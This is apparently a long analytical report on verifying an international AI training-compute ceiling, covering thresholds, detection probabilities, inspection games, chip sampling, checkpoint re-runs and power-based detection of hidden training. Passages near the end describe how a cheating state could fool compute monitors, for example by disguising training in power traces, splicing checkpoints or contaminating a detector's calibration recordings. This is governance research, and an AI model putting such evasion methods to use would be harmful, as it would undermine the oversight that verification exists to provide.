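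Changing what the agreement measures does not avoid the problem. Pachocki proposes a limit based on perplexity, or the equivalent "pretraining loss", which developers measure before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model further by rewarding successful answers. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability while the loss stays the same. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

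### Capability from computation at the time of use

A state can also get better results from a model without training it further. Many models give better answers when they work through a problem at length, or when many copies attempt it at once. This takes compute, but the 10^26 agreement would not limit it because it isn't training.

A model's active parameters are the numbers inside it that it uses for each token (a word or part of a word). Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for every token, so a model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s could produce ten million tokens a second, enough to run 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Utilization is usually lower when running models than when training them, but a tenth of that output would still be enough for 20,000 copies.

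Once a forbidden training run ends, the same chips can immediately run the resulting model on a large scale. The verifying state has to consider the rival's total stock of chips as well as its largest run, because a state with more chips can get much more work out of an equally good model.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until it yields a decisive advantage. The IAEA can use chemistry and engineering to estimate it for nuclear material. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI, because nobody knows which model would be decisive, and developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce. The verifying state also doesn't know how good its rival's methods are. A sixfold improvement in those methods would cut a job on the same chips from 290 days to 48.

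A run can also be legal for most of its duration. Suppose the inspected state declares a run of just under 10^26 operations at a site with 100,000 H100s. The run reaches the ceiling after 29 days. If the engineers let it continue, it will have used twice the permitted amount after another 29 days. There is no excess to detect before day 29, so the verifying state has less than a month to notice the breach, confirm it and respond. With 30,000 chips, it would have more than three months.

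The agreement would also need to count every operation that went into a model, including those used to make the earlier model it was built from. If the count restarted each time engineers resumed work on a finished model, a state could exceed the ceiling in several steps that were each legal.

Early detection matters more here than it did for most nuclear violations because a trained model is a file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls AI systems "trivially copyable". A state that found the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar could press for its demolition, and satellites could then confirm that the building was gone. If a rival agrees to delete a forbidden model, nobody can confirm that it kept no copy. Shutting down the rival's data center would limit how many copies it could run there, but the rival could still have the model.

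The verifying state therefore needs to detect the violation during the run. Inspectors who come every 90 days will visit at least three times during a 290-day run, but a 48-day run can start and finish between two visits. An alarm on the last day doesn't help much either, because collecting the data, analysing it and agreeing on a response must all happen before the run ends.

Watching for unexpectedly good models is slower still. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. In simulations with no change of pace, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. The method also works only on models that outsiders can test. AI companies already keep stronger models than the ones they release, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points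 out in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A state that had broken a treaty would have even more reason to keep the resulting model secret.

A verifying state can tolerate a later alarm if it has kept enough chips and a plan for its own large training run, because it can start that run within days and may be only a few months behind its rival.

### The thresholds in treaty proposals

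*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, allows runs ten times as large. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, set the threshold at 10^27. The last column below shows the result of the arithmetic above for each threshold.

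| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | H100s needed to reach the ceiling in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models with no more than a tenth of the compute that either of the two highest ceilings allows. A limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves far more room for methods to improve, but a state could break it in three months with 320 chips, and satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 chips or more.

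Two of the proposals also limit how fast a site may compute. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10^19 operations per second, the top speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, such a site would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so the speed limit is much stricter than the ceiling. Aguirre's maximum is ten times as high. A speed limit gives the verifying state more time to notice a long training run. It also restricts how many copies of a model one site can run, which a limit on training does not.

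Scher and colleagues instead set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of a finished model. This makes sense given how much capability reinforcement learning has added.

### Lowering the limits

The obvious remedy for an aging threshold is to lower it on a schedule. McCandlish said that Anthropic used to treat 10^26 operations as the starting point for regulating large developers in the United States, but has recommended 10^25 since June. Sacks objects that the lower figure could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors.

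Between rivals, the larger problem is that each reduction in the ceiling makes cheating easier to hide, because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. To keep pace with sixfold yearly gains, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The number of H100s needed to exceed it in 90 days would fall from about 32,000 to below 10,000 after eight months, 5,400 after one year and 900 after two.

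Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect inspectors to keep control of known sites and newly made chips as the limit falls, though at a rising cost, because inspectors track those chips individually. The search for hidden chips fails first. Lowering the limit therefore works much better if the verifying state already knows where nearly all the chips are before the reductions begin.

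### Limiting research

The alternative is to slow improvements in AI methods so that the threshold goes out of date less quickly. Scher's study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a lasting halt would need restrictions on research as well as chips. It lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblower programs, interviews and software that reviews a company's code.

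Inspectors have little chance of catching the early stages of research. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Later stages are easier to detect because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need much more compute to find out which.

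Inspectors, or software acting for them, could review the code of each large training run at declared data centers for unfamiliar methods. A state might still discover a better method in secret, but it would risk exposure by using it at any inspected site, so it could use the method freely only on hidden chips.

States can also get evidence from people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, few enough for states to interview them and for intelligence agencies to track them. States could offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for their families. Scher also estimates, informally and speculatively, that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This estimate seems least applicable to a project that a government runs itself.

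The human evidence will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk. Its remaining requirement would be chips, which is why Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for research limits too.

Governments could instead limit the compute that developers spend on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If labor stays the same, a 90% cut in research compute reduces the pace to about 35% of its previous level. Sixfold yearly gains would become roughly twofold, and the operations required for a given capability would take more than three and a half years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25, instead of 15 months. More AI labor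 would offset some of the slowdown, and the exponents are rough assumptions.

California's governor has recommended a law that would let the state cap the compute a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A similar cap between rival states would at least limit something inspectors can count. But inspectors would still have to distinguish research from the ordinary work that the same chips do for customers, which Scher warns could be difficult under most realistic definitions of forbidden research.

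## How likely must detection be, and what does a clean result prove?

Once a verifying state knows which breaches it must catch and how early, it has to decide how high its probability of catching them must be. A rival deciding whether to cheat weighs that probability against what it would gain. The verifying state also needs it to judge how reassuring a clean inspection report is. Both calculations are short, but some of the numbers in them are political guesses.

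### The detection probability that deters

From here on, let p be the detection probability, the chance that the verifying state notices a breach in time to respond. Let G be what the rival gains if nobody notices and L what it loses if somebody does, both compared with complying. A cheat can expect to gain (1 − p)G and to lose pL. Complying is at least as good a choice when pL is no smaller than (1 − p)G, which is to say when

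p ≥ G / (G + L).

| Gain divided by loss (G/L) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

According to Dewey, the case for relaxed standards in the SALT era rested partly on the assumption that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. A 10% chance of detection deters a cheat only if the harm from exposure is at least nine times the gain from success. The inspections discussed in 1963 would have given an even lower chance of detection. Random visits would have deterred a single secret test only if the harm from exposure was about ten times the value of the test under the American proposal of seven visits, or 24 times under the Soviet offer of three.

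If cheating could give a state a decisive lead, the required probability of detection may be unattainable. G is then enormous, and L shrinks because a state that has already pulled ahead has little to fear from sanctions. A cheating state that has copied its model may also keep most of its gains after it is caught. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, shows that no detection system, however good, deters a rival that would rather cheat and be accused than comply and be left alone. In the formula, L is then negative.

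A verifying state can reduce what its rival would gain by cheating if it keeps a large training run of its own ready to start. Cutting that gain, G, from nine times L to three times L lowers the required probability of detection from 90% to 75%. Reducing G this way may well be easier than improving inspections enough to raise the probability of detection from 75% to 90%.

The punishment also has to be credible. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the verifying state would respond to a detected breach, the loss it expects from being caught is halved. If a 75% chance of detection would otherwise have been enough to deter the rival, it now takes an 86% chance. Better satellites can only partly make up for a weak response.

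False alarms also raise the required detection probability. Suppose the gain from undetected cheating, G, equals the loss from being caught, L. If an innocent state has a 20% chance of being accused and would also lose L, the required probability rises from 50% to 60%.

In many applications, payoffs such as G and L can be estimated "only very roughly or not at all", according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph written in support of IAEA safeguards. This makes it dangerous to aim for exactly the required probability of detection. Weissenberger points out that a verifying state does best when its alarms are just strict enough to deter cheating, because stricter alarms produce more false accusations, but that a small error there can lead the rival to cheat. Aiming somewhat above the required probability therefore seems sensible.

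The probability of detection needed to deter cheating may also differ between the two rivals. A state that is behind could gain more from a secret run than one that is ahead, so a system that deters one might fail to deter the other. IAEA administrators once tried to replace the incentives of different states with a technical quantity, and the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Avenhaus and Krieger, who recount this, agree with Bennett.

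Their own work does show what an inspector can achieve without knowing the payoffs. In one example, a thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation, and the inspector may make one extra visit after the first, second or third quarter. The rival gains steadily for as long as it cheats undetected, and neither side knows the other's plan. The inspector does best by choosing among the three dates at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Whenever the rival starts cheating, the expected time before detection is then at most five and a half months. The rival will comply if the punishment outweighs what it could gain in that time. If the extra visit misses half of all violations, the maximum expected time rises to eight months.

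The inspector can use this lottery without knowing G or L, because the same schedule is best whether or not the rival can be deterred. The payoffs determine only whether one visit is enough. One visit is probably not enough for a compute limit, since a 48-day training run would end long before the average time of detection.

### What a clean result is worth

To judge how likely it is that the rival is cheating after a check, the verifying state needs more than the detection probability. It also needs to know how often the check raises false alarms and the prior, which is how likely cheating seemed before the check.

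Imagine 1,000 situations in which the verifying state thinks there is a 20% chance of a violation. The rival is cheating in 200 of them and complying in 800. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 180 of the violations and misses 20. It also raises an alarm in 40 of the compliant cases and returns a clean result in the other 760. So 20 of the 780 clean results, or about 2.6%, are missed violations, and 180 of the 220 alarms, or about 82%, are real.

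| Chance of violation before the check | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 27% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 95% |

A good check can therefore produce alarms that are mostly false. With a prior of 2%, innocent cases so outnumber guilty ones that even a 5% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real detections. The resulting 27% chance of a violation is enough to justify a diplomatic question, but a government that would leave the agreement only if 90% sure should stay in. It should also stay in after an alarm at a prior of 20%, when the chance of a violation is 82%. A second alarm from an independent check of the same quality would raise the 82% to about 99%, and the 27% to about 87%.

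The 90% figure refers to a breach of a particular size. The same monitoring might have only a 30% chance of detecting a run 20% over the ceiling. If a state had put the probability of such a small breach at 20%, a clean result would then lower it only to about 16%.

Governments have often described verification by its detection probability alone. In 1979 Harold Brown explained that American intelligence called a 90% to 100% chance of detection "high confidence" and a 10% to 50% chance "low". In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) argues that no single number can describe a system, since a government can achieve perfect detection by treating any evidence as a violation. O'Neill prefers a curve that plots the chance of a correct accusation against the chance of a false one for every level of evidence a government might require. The instruments determine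 the curve, and the government picks a point on it based on how strongly it suspects a violation and how bad it thinks a false accusation or a missed violation would be.

False alarms also accumulate. A state that runs a check every month, with a 5% false alarm rate each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it left the agreement after any alarm, the agreement would probably end within two years even if the rival complied perfectly.

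The prior probability of a violation is the hardest number to defend. O'Neill notes that two groups can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because they began with different views of the other side. If the accusing government started at 20% and the accused insists that 2% was fair, the same alarm raises those figures to 82% and 27%, and it cannot show which starting figure was right. History supports a low one. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Inspector Leadership*, observe that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. It is doubtful that this record carries over to a race for the most capable AI, where the temptation to cheat may be much greater.

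Rivals could agree on how accurate the check is even if they disagree about how likely cheating is. With a check that flags 90% of cheats and 5% of compliers, an alarm is 18 times as likely from a cheat as from a complier, and a clean result is 9.5 times as likely from a complier as from a cheat (95% against 10%). The two sides could estimate these ratios in joint trials before the agreement took effect. Each government would then apply them to its own prior estimate of whether the other was cheating. Any dispute over an alarm would be about motives, because the two sides would already have settled how accurate the check is.

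### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Some detection probabilities can be calculated. Suppose a state has declared N chips and V of them are breaking the rules, perhaps because someone has moved them or altered their monitoring features. A chip picked at random is in order with probability 1 − V/N. The chance that n random picks all miss the violation is (1 − V/N)^n, which is close to e^(−nV/N) when V is a small part of N. For a detection probability of p, inspectors therefore need to examine about

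n ≈ N × ln(1/(1 − p)) / V

chips. The logarithm is 0.7 for 50% detection, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, so going from 90% to 99% only doubles the work. At a site with 100,000 chips, of which 3,000 are missing, inspectors would need to ask for about 77 chips to have a 90% chance of asking for a missing one.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, applies nearly the same formula to all the world's chips. Inspectors would name serial numbers at random, and the operator would have to produce those chips for examination. Baker supposes that a serious violation would occupy 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of 2.5 billion, a total Baker deliberately set far above production at the time. For 90% detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year (the formula above gives 57,600 to 576,000). Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors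 already examine about 140,000 inventory items a year, so even the larger number is only about four times as many.

A cheat cannot increase the total amount of inspection needed by working faster. Doing a year's work in three months takes four times as many chips, so each round of inspection can be a quarter of the size, and four rounds a year add up to the same total. The verifying state must still inspect often enough that one round falls within the run.

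The number of chips to examine grows as the ceiling falls. If a rival has declared five million H100s and needs about 32,000 of them to exceed the ceiling in 90 days, each round requires a sample of 360 chips. If the ceiling then falls by a factor of six each year, the sample grows to about 2,100 after one year and 12,800 after two, which is still manageable.

Errors in the records could be a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose one serial number in a thousand is wrong for some innocent reason, such as a technician replacing a broken chip without recording it. A sample of 58,000 would then turn up about 58 mismatches, along with the two or three real violations that Baker's calculation relies on. Inspectors would have to investigate every mismatch. Random sampling also covers only the chips the state has declared.

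### Weak tasks and independent checks

To verify the 10^26 agreement, a state must complete several tasks, including checking what the declared chips did and ruling out undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem this way. The state must succeed at every task, because a rival needs only one gap to cheat.

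Suppose the verifying state has a 95% chance of catching a false description of a training run, a 90% chance of catching chips that leave a declared site, and a 40% chance of finding a secret data center. A rival that knows this will build the secret data center, so the regime is only about 40% effective. Raising the 95% to 99% would not help. If building in secret is expensive, the option is less attractive, and the weakness in detecting it may matter a little less. In O'Neill's model, making a violation more expensive always makes it less likely.

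A rival could also commit a small violation under each task. Baker warns that the margins of error for the tasks add up, so each must be tighter than the margin for the agreement as a whole. If inspectors would overlook 10,000 chips under each of four tasks, a rival could assemble 40,000, enough to exceed the ceiling in 90 days. To keep the total below 32,000, inspectors must be able to catch any violation of 8,000 chips or more under each task.

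A state is more likely to catch a violation if several checks cover the same task. If three independent checks each have a 60% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch it about 94% of the time. Five such checks would catch it about 99% of the time. This makes Baker and colleagues' design attractive, since it has six "largely independent" layers, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs.

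More checks also bring more false alarms. If each of the three checks has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will go off in 14% of innocent cases. A state that waits for alarms from at least two cuts this to 0.7% and still catches 65% of violations, more than it would with any one check alone. If the prior probability of a violation is 2%, a single alarm from one check raises it to 20%, while alarms from at least two of the three raise it to 65%. The verifying state might reasonably ask questions after one alarm and accuse only after two.

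All of this assumes that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases the rival has found a trick that defeats all three, and that otherwise each check works 86% of the time. Each check still catches about 60% of violations overall, but the three together catch only 70%, compared with 94% if their failures were unrelated. Adding ten more checks that the same trick defeats would leave the figure at 70%.

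Different checks seem likely to share blind spots. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. A small, carefully chosen team could defeat both. A compromised supplier might tamper with both a chip's security features and the device meant to monitor the chip. A rival will deliberately look for such shared weaknesses, because a trick that defeats several checks at once is more useful to it than separate tricks for each check.

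For this reason, a count of layers is weak evidence. Baker (2023) counts at least five layers against the use of undeclared chips and three against tampering. It tentatively calls such a system highly reliable, partly because some layers appear capable of 90% detection, but nobody has built one. The later RAND paper is more cautious and predicts that cheats could get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. Trying to defeat several layers at once would reveal more about their independence than testing each one separately.

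### Why better detection may not improve behavior

In practice, each side adjusts to the other, so the probability of detection isn't fixed, as assumed so far. Mathematicians have studied this contest as the inspection game since the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a game in which an inspector checks a party that may want to break its obligations and will plan any violation strategically.

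In a simple model, if the rival never cheats, the verifying state has no reason to keep paying for inspections. But if the inspections stop, the rival has every reason to cheat. Neither side can stick to one course, so both act unpredictably. The verifying state inspects just often enough that the rival expects to do no better by cheating than by complying, and the rival cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost.

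Suppose G equals L, so that an even bet means a 50% chance of detection. If inspections catch 60% of violations, the state inspects 83% of the time. If they catch 90%, it inspects only 56% of the time. The overall chance of detection is 50% in both cases. A state will therefore inspect less often as its technology improves, a result that Wittman (1989) lists among several "paradoxes of information" in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*.

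Better inspection technology may reduce or increase cheating. In this simple game, the rival cheats with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the average damage it would prevent if there were a violation. If an inspection costs 6% of the damage from an undetected violation, better technology at the same cost lowers the rate of cheating from 10% to 6.7%. If the better inspection costs twice as much, cheating rises to 13.3%, because the state is more reluctant to pay for it.

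In O'Neill's model, cheating can increase for another reason. The verifying state does not know how badly the rival wants to cheat, and it chooses how much evidence to demand before making an accusation. With a new instrument that rarely raises false alarms, the state may become more cautious about accusing. In one example, it accepts a detection probability half a percentage point lower in exchange for a false-alarm probability 13.5 points lower. The rival anticipates this, and the probability of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new instrument because it leads to far fewer false accusations.

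Better detectors can also leave a government less sure whether an alarm indicates a violation. O'Neill compares a crude detector, which catches 30% of violations and has a 20% false alarm rate, with a better one whose rates are 76% and 10%. Under the crude detector, the rival cheats 53% of the time, and the chance of a violation after an alarm is 63%. Under the better one, the rival cheats only 12% of the time, and that chance is 50%. The verifying state is then as uncertain as it can be, but only because it had good reason to expect compliance before the alarm. On this argument, Reagan administration officials were wrong to want verification that left as little ambiguity as possible.

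The examples show only that such outcomes are possible, because O'Neill chose the payoffs to produce them. O'Neill presents the model as a way to reason clearly about verification, not to predict numbers. Still, the examples undermine the assumption that every improvement in detection brings more compliance.

A verifying state can avoid much of the guessing about what its rival will do by committing to a strategy in advance. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour worked out an "optimal inducement strategy" in a 1988 book. As Weissenberger describes it, the state has a detector of fixed quality but may sometimes ignore it and simply accept or accuse. The state announces probabilities for these choices that make compliance the rival's better option. But once the rival complies, the state would be better off accepting everything without looking. The rival knows this, so the announcement works only if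 the state cannot secretly go back on it.

Weissenberger considers when checking is worthwhile for a state that is unsure whether its rival would comply anyway or would cheat unless deterred. Checking deters cheating but produces some false alarms. If false alarms happened 5% of the time and each did as much harm as a missed violation, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival would cheat if unchecked was above 5%, leaving aside the cost of the inspections. Rumsfeld's defense of the Moscow Treaty amounted to saying that this chance was close to zero, which few governments would say about a rival in AI.

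von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows how much commitment can achieve, and where it stops. The inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the rival can count them. If both sides choose freely in each period, the rival sometimes cheats even while visits remain. If the inspector commits to the same odds beforehand, using something like a roulette wheel that the rival can verify, the rival complies for as long as any visits are left. Then it cheats in every remaining period in which it has something to gain.

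An annual quota of inspections, like those Washington and Moscow negotiated over in 1963, has this flaw. If the inspectors have used their last visit by June, a rival has six months to carry out a training run. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and set the dates by public lottery, so that the rival never knows that no more visits are coming. Suppose G is three times L, and a visit at any point during a forbidden run has a 90% chance of exposing it. A monthly lottery would have to send inspectors 41% of the time if the run takes three months, and 83% of the time if it takes one month.

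## What must be known about the data centers a rival declares?

A state that wants to know whether a rival has obeyed a compute limit has four things to establish, according to Baker and colleagues:

- The rival has described its declared computations truthfully.
- Those computations obey the agreement.
- The declared chips have done no other large computations.
- The rival has no large clusters of chips that it left out of its declaration.

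Together these points imply compliance, because every large computation is either declared or undeclared. A declared computation complies if its description is true and the agreement allows what it describes. An undeclared one must have run on either declared chips or hidden ones, and the last two points rule out both. A rival that wants to cheat will look for the point that the verifying state checks least well.

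At the site with 30,000 H100s that ran near full load for 100 days, the inspected state declared a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations and said the remaining capacity served customers. The state could be lying about the run, for instance by hiding that the run started from an earlier model that had already taken 6 × 10^25 operations, which would bring the total above the 10^26 ceiling. It could have declared an illegal run honestly and hoped nobody would add up the operations. It could have trained a second model on the chips that supposedly served customers. Or it could have trained that model at a hidden site, which no amount of checking at this one would reveal.

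### Counting the chips

Inspectors would begin by counting the chips, listing their serial numbers and installing cameras. Seals on the server cabinets would show whether anyone had opened them since the last visit. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that states could start doing this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors compare each building with its plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does.

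The number of chips limits how much computation a site can have done. In 100 days, 30,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. At 50% utilization, instead of the 40% assumed so far, that is enough for 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the example site could have broken the ceiling on its own. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about 15 months to reach the ceiling even at 50%. Inspectors could almost clear such a site by counting its chips, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of this size might share one large run.

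Chips could also report their own location between visits. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays in its answers would show roughly where it was. It would sign those answers with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Present chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 overview of Scher and Thiergart's report.

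### One training run from start to finish

In a full check of the declared run, the verifying state would supply a random number before training began. The inspected state would have to use that number to set the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Starting from random parameters would ensure that the model was not a continuation of an earlier one.

During the run, the engineers would regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, and give the verifying state its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the checkpoint, but even a tiny change to the file would produce a different hash. The inspected state could keep its checkpoints secret, but it could not later pass off an altered checkpoint as the original. If it saved 10,000 checkpoints during the run, it would save one about every 14 minutes.

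When the training run ends, the inspected state declares what it did. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of data. A model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which matches the declaration.

The verifying state then randomly picks, say, 60 of the 10,000 intervals between checkpoints. For each interval, the inspected state brings the two checkpoints, the data and the code to a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. Technicians confirm that the files match the hashes, re-run the interval from the first checkpoint and check whether the result matches the second. If 5% of the intervals were false, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

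Re-running these 60 intervals takes 0.6% of the original computation, or about ten days on 1,000 H100s. If the engineers had saved only 1,000 checkpoints, each interval would be ten times as long, and re-running 60 of them would take more than three months. Saving checkpoints more often shortens the check but requires more storage.

An honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, describes how its author reproduced a small model's answers exactly by recording the order of the additions. That test ran a finished model, and one reader objected that training is harder to reproduce because every piece of software involved would have to behave identically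 each time. The author suggests verifying the use of finished models first and relying on audits of those models until methods for training are ready. Inexact matching may be good enough, however. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

A more serious problem is that a record can pass the re-run without being the model's true history. A cheat might join the first half of one training run to the second half of another. Only the interval containing the join would be false, and 60 random tests would have a 0.6% chance of including it. The verifying state would need tests that take little enough compute to run on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. It could also check whether each checkpoint fits the data it was just trained on unusually well, as genuine checkpoints do. A cheat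 might also submit "training" code that copies in precomputed parameters, so someone has to examine the code too.

Baker and colleagues found only limited experimental tests of these defenses. One of the best defenses, fixing the order of the training data in advance, does not work for reinforcement learning in which a model generates its own data as it trains. This is a large gap because so much capability now comes from reinforcement learning.

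Once the description is verified, checking the run against the rules is fairly simple. The run took 6 × 10^25 operations, started from scratch and stayed under the ceiling. But the agreement must specify how to count repeated calculations. Engineers often have chips recalculate a result because that is faster than fetching it from memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires.

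### Accounting for the rest of the time

At 40% utilization, the declared run used about 42 million of the site's 72 million chip-hours. The inspected state must account for the other 30 million and show that the run needed 42 million.

If its engineers actually achieved 50% utilization, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the run would have taken 33 million chip-hours, leaving more than 8 million for something else. At the same utilization, those hours are enough for a secret run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is far below the ceiling but above the level at which the inspected state must declare a run.

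The verifying state could guard against this by assuming 50% and allowing the run only 33 million chip-hours. But an honest state that managed only 40% could not then account for 8 million of the chip-hours it used. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could help the other side's engineers reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps pay for the help with part of the savings. Washington seems unlikely to do this for Beijing, so this margin of error will probably remain for some time. Re-running the declared work would narrow the margin. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites a finding that the limit on hidden computation inferred from power use becomes much tighter when the verifying state can do this.

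### Telling training from customer service

The remaining 30 million chip-hours supposedly went to running finished models for customers. Electricity use offers one way to check, because it follows a regular pattern during training as the chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the model. Serving customers produces no such pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished the three kinds of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

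The researchers then tried to disguise the training in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned only the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed ordinary use of a model with brief updates to a small set of added parameters, and the software caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the short dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

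Chips already measure their own power use and temperature. In a study that Gargiulo and Kulp discuss, Rahman and Tajdari used those readings to identify training with similar accuracy. But the operator's software reports the readings and could send old ones in place of current ones. A sensor that belongs to the verifying state avoids this problem.

Kimpson's detector is trained only on declared work and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip behaved the same way, a site with 30,000 chips would produce about 80,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden run would involve thousands of chips at once. That would work only if false alarms stay isolated, and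 a software update might trigger them on every chip at the site. The false alarm rate in normal use is also very uncertain, because the chip sat idle for most of the 8.8 hours and served a model for less than half an hour.

Kimpson also found a way to disable the detector without raising an alarm. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would have to watch the inspected state make these recordings. They would also have to test the detector regularly with training that closely resembles the declared work. More obvious training still set off the detector, so testing with it would not reveal the tampering.

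Metering a whole data center's power would take far less equipment than putting a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. With only two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1% false alarm rate. Drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was the only one of eight disguises that succeeded. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. The false alarm rate for a full day was 0.1%, or about one false alarm every three years at a site monitored daily. In small training experiments, models trained with this disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same quality.

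These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues generated all their data from a model of a data center. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm. At the example site, the declared training run would itself produce the rhythm the meter is meant to detect, so the agreement could require the inspected state to meter its training separately from its service to customers.

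The evidence on detecting training through power monitoring is very new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, found no published study that gave a false alarm rate for this method.

### Reading and limiting network traffic

Power use can suggest that a chip is training, but it cannot show which model. Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, could come closer to identifying the model. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues think they would require new versions of the equipment around the chips, because the links are proprietary and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. Taps between servers are easier to add but reveal less, and they could keep only samples, because the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Researchers have not yet worked out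 how to prove from such samples that a cluster did only the declared work.

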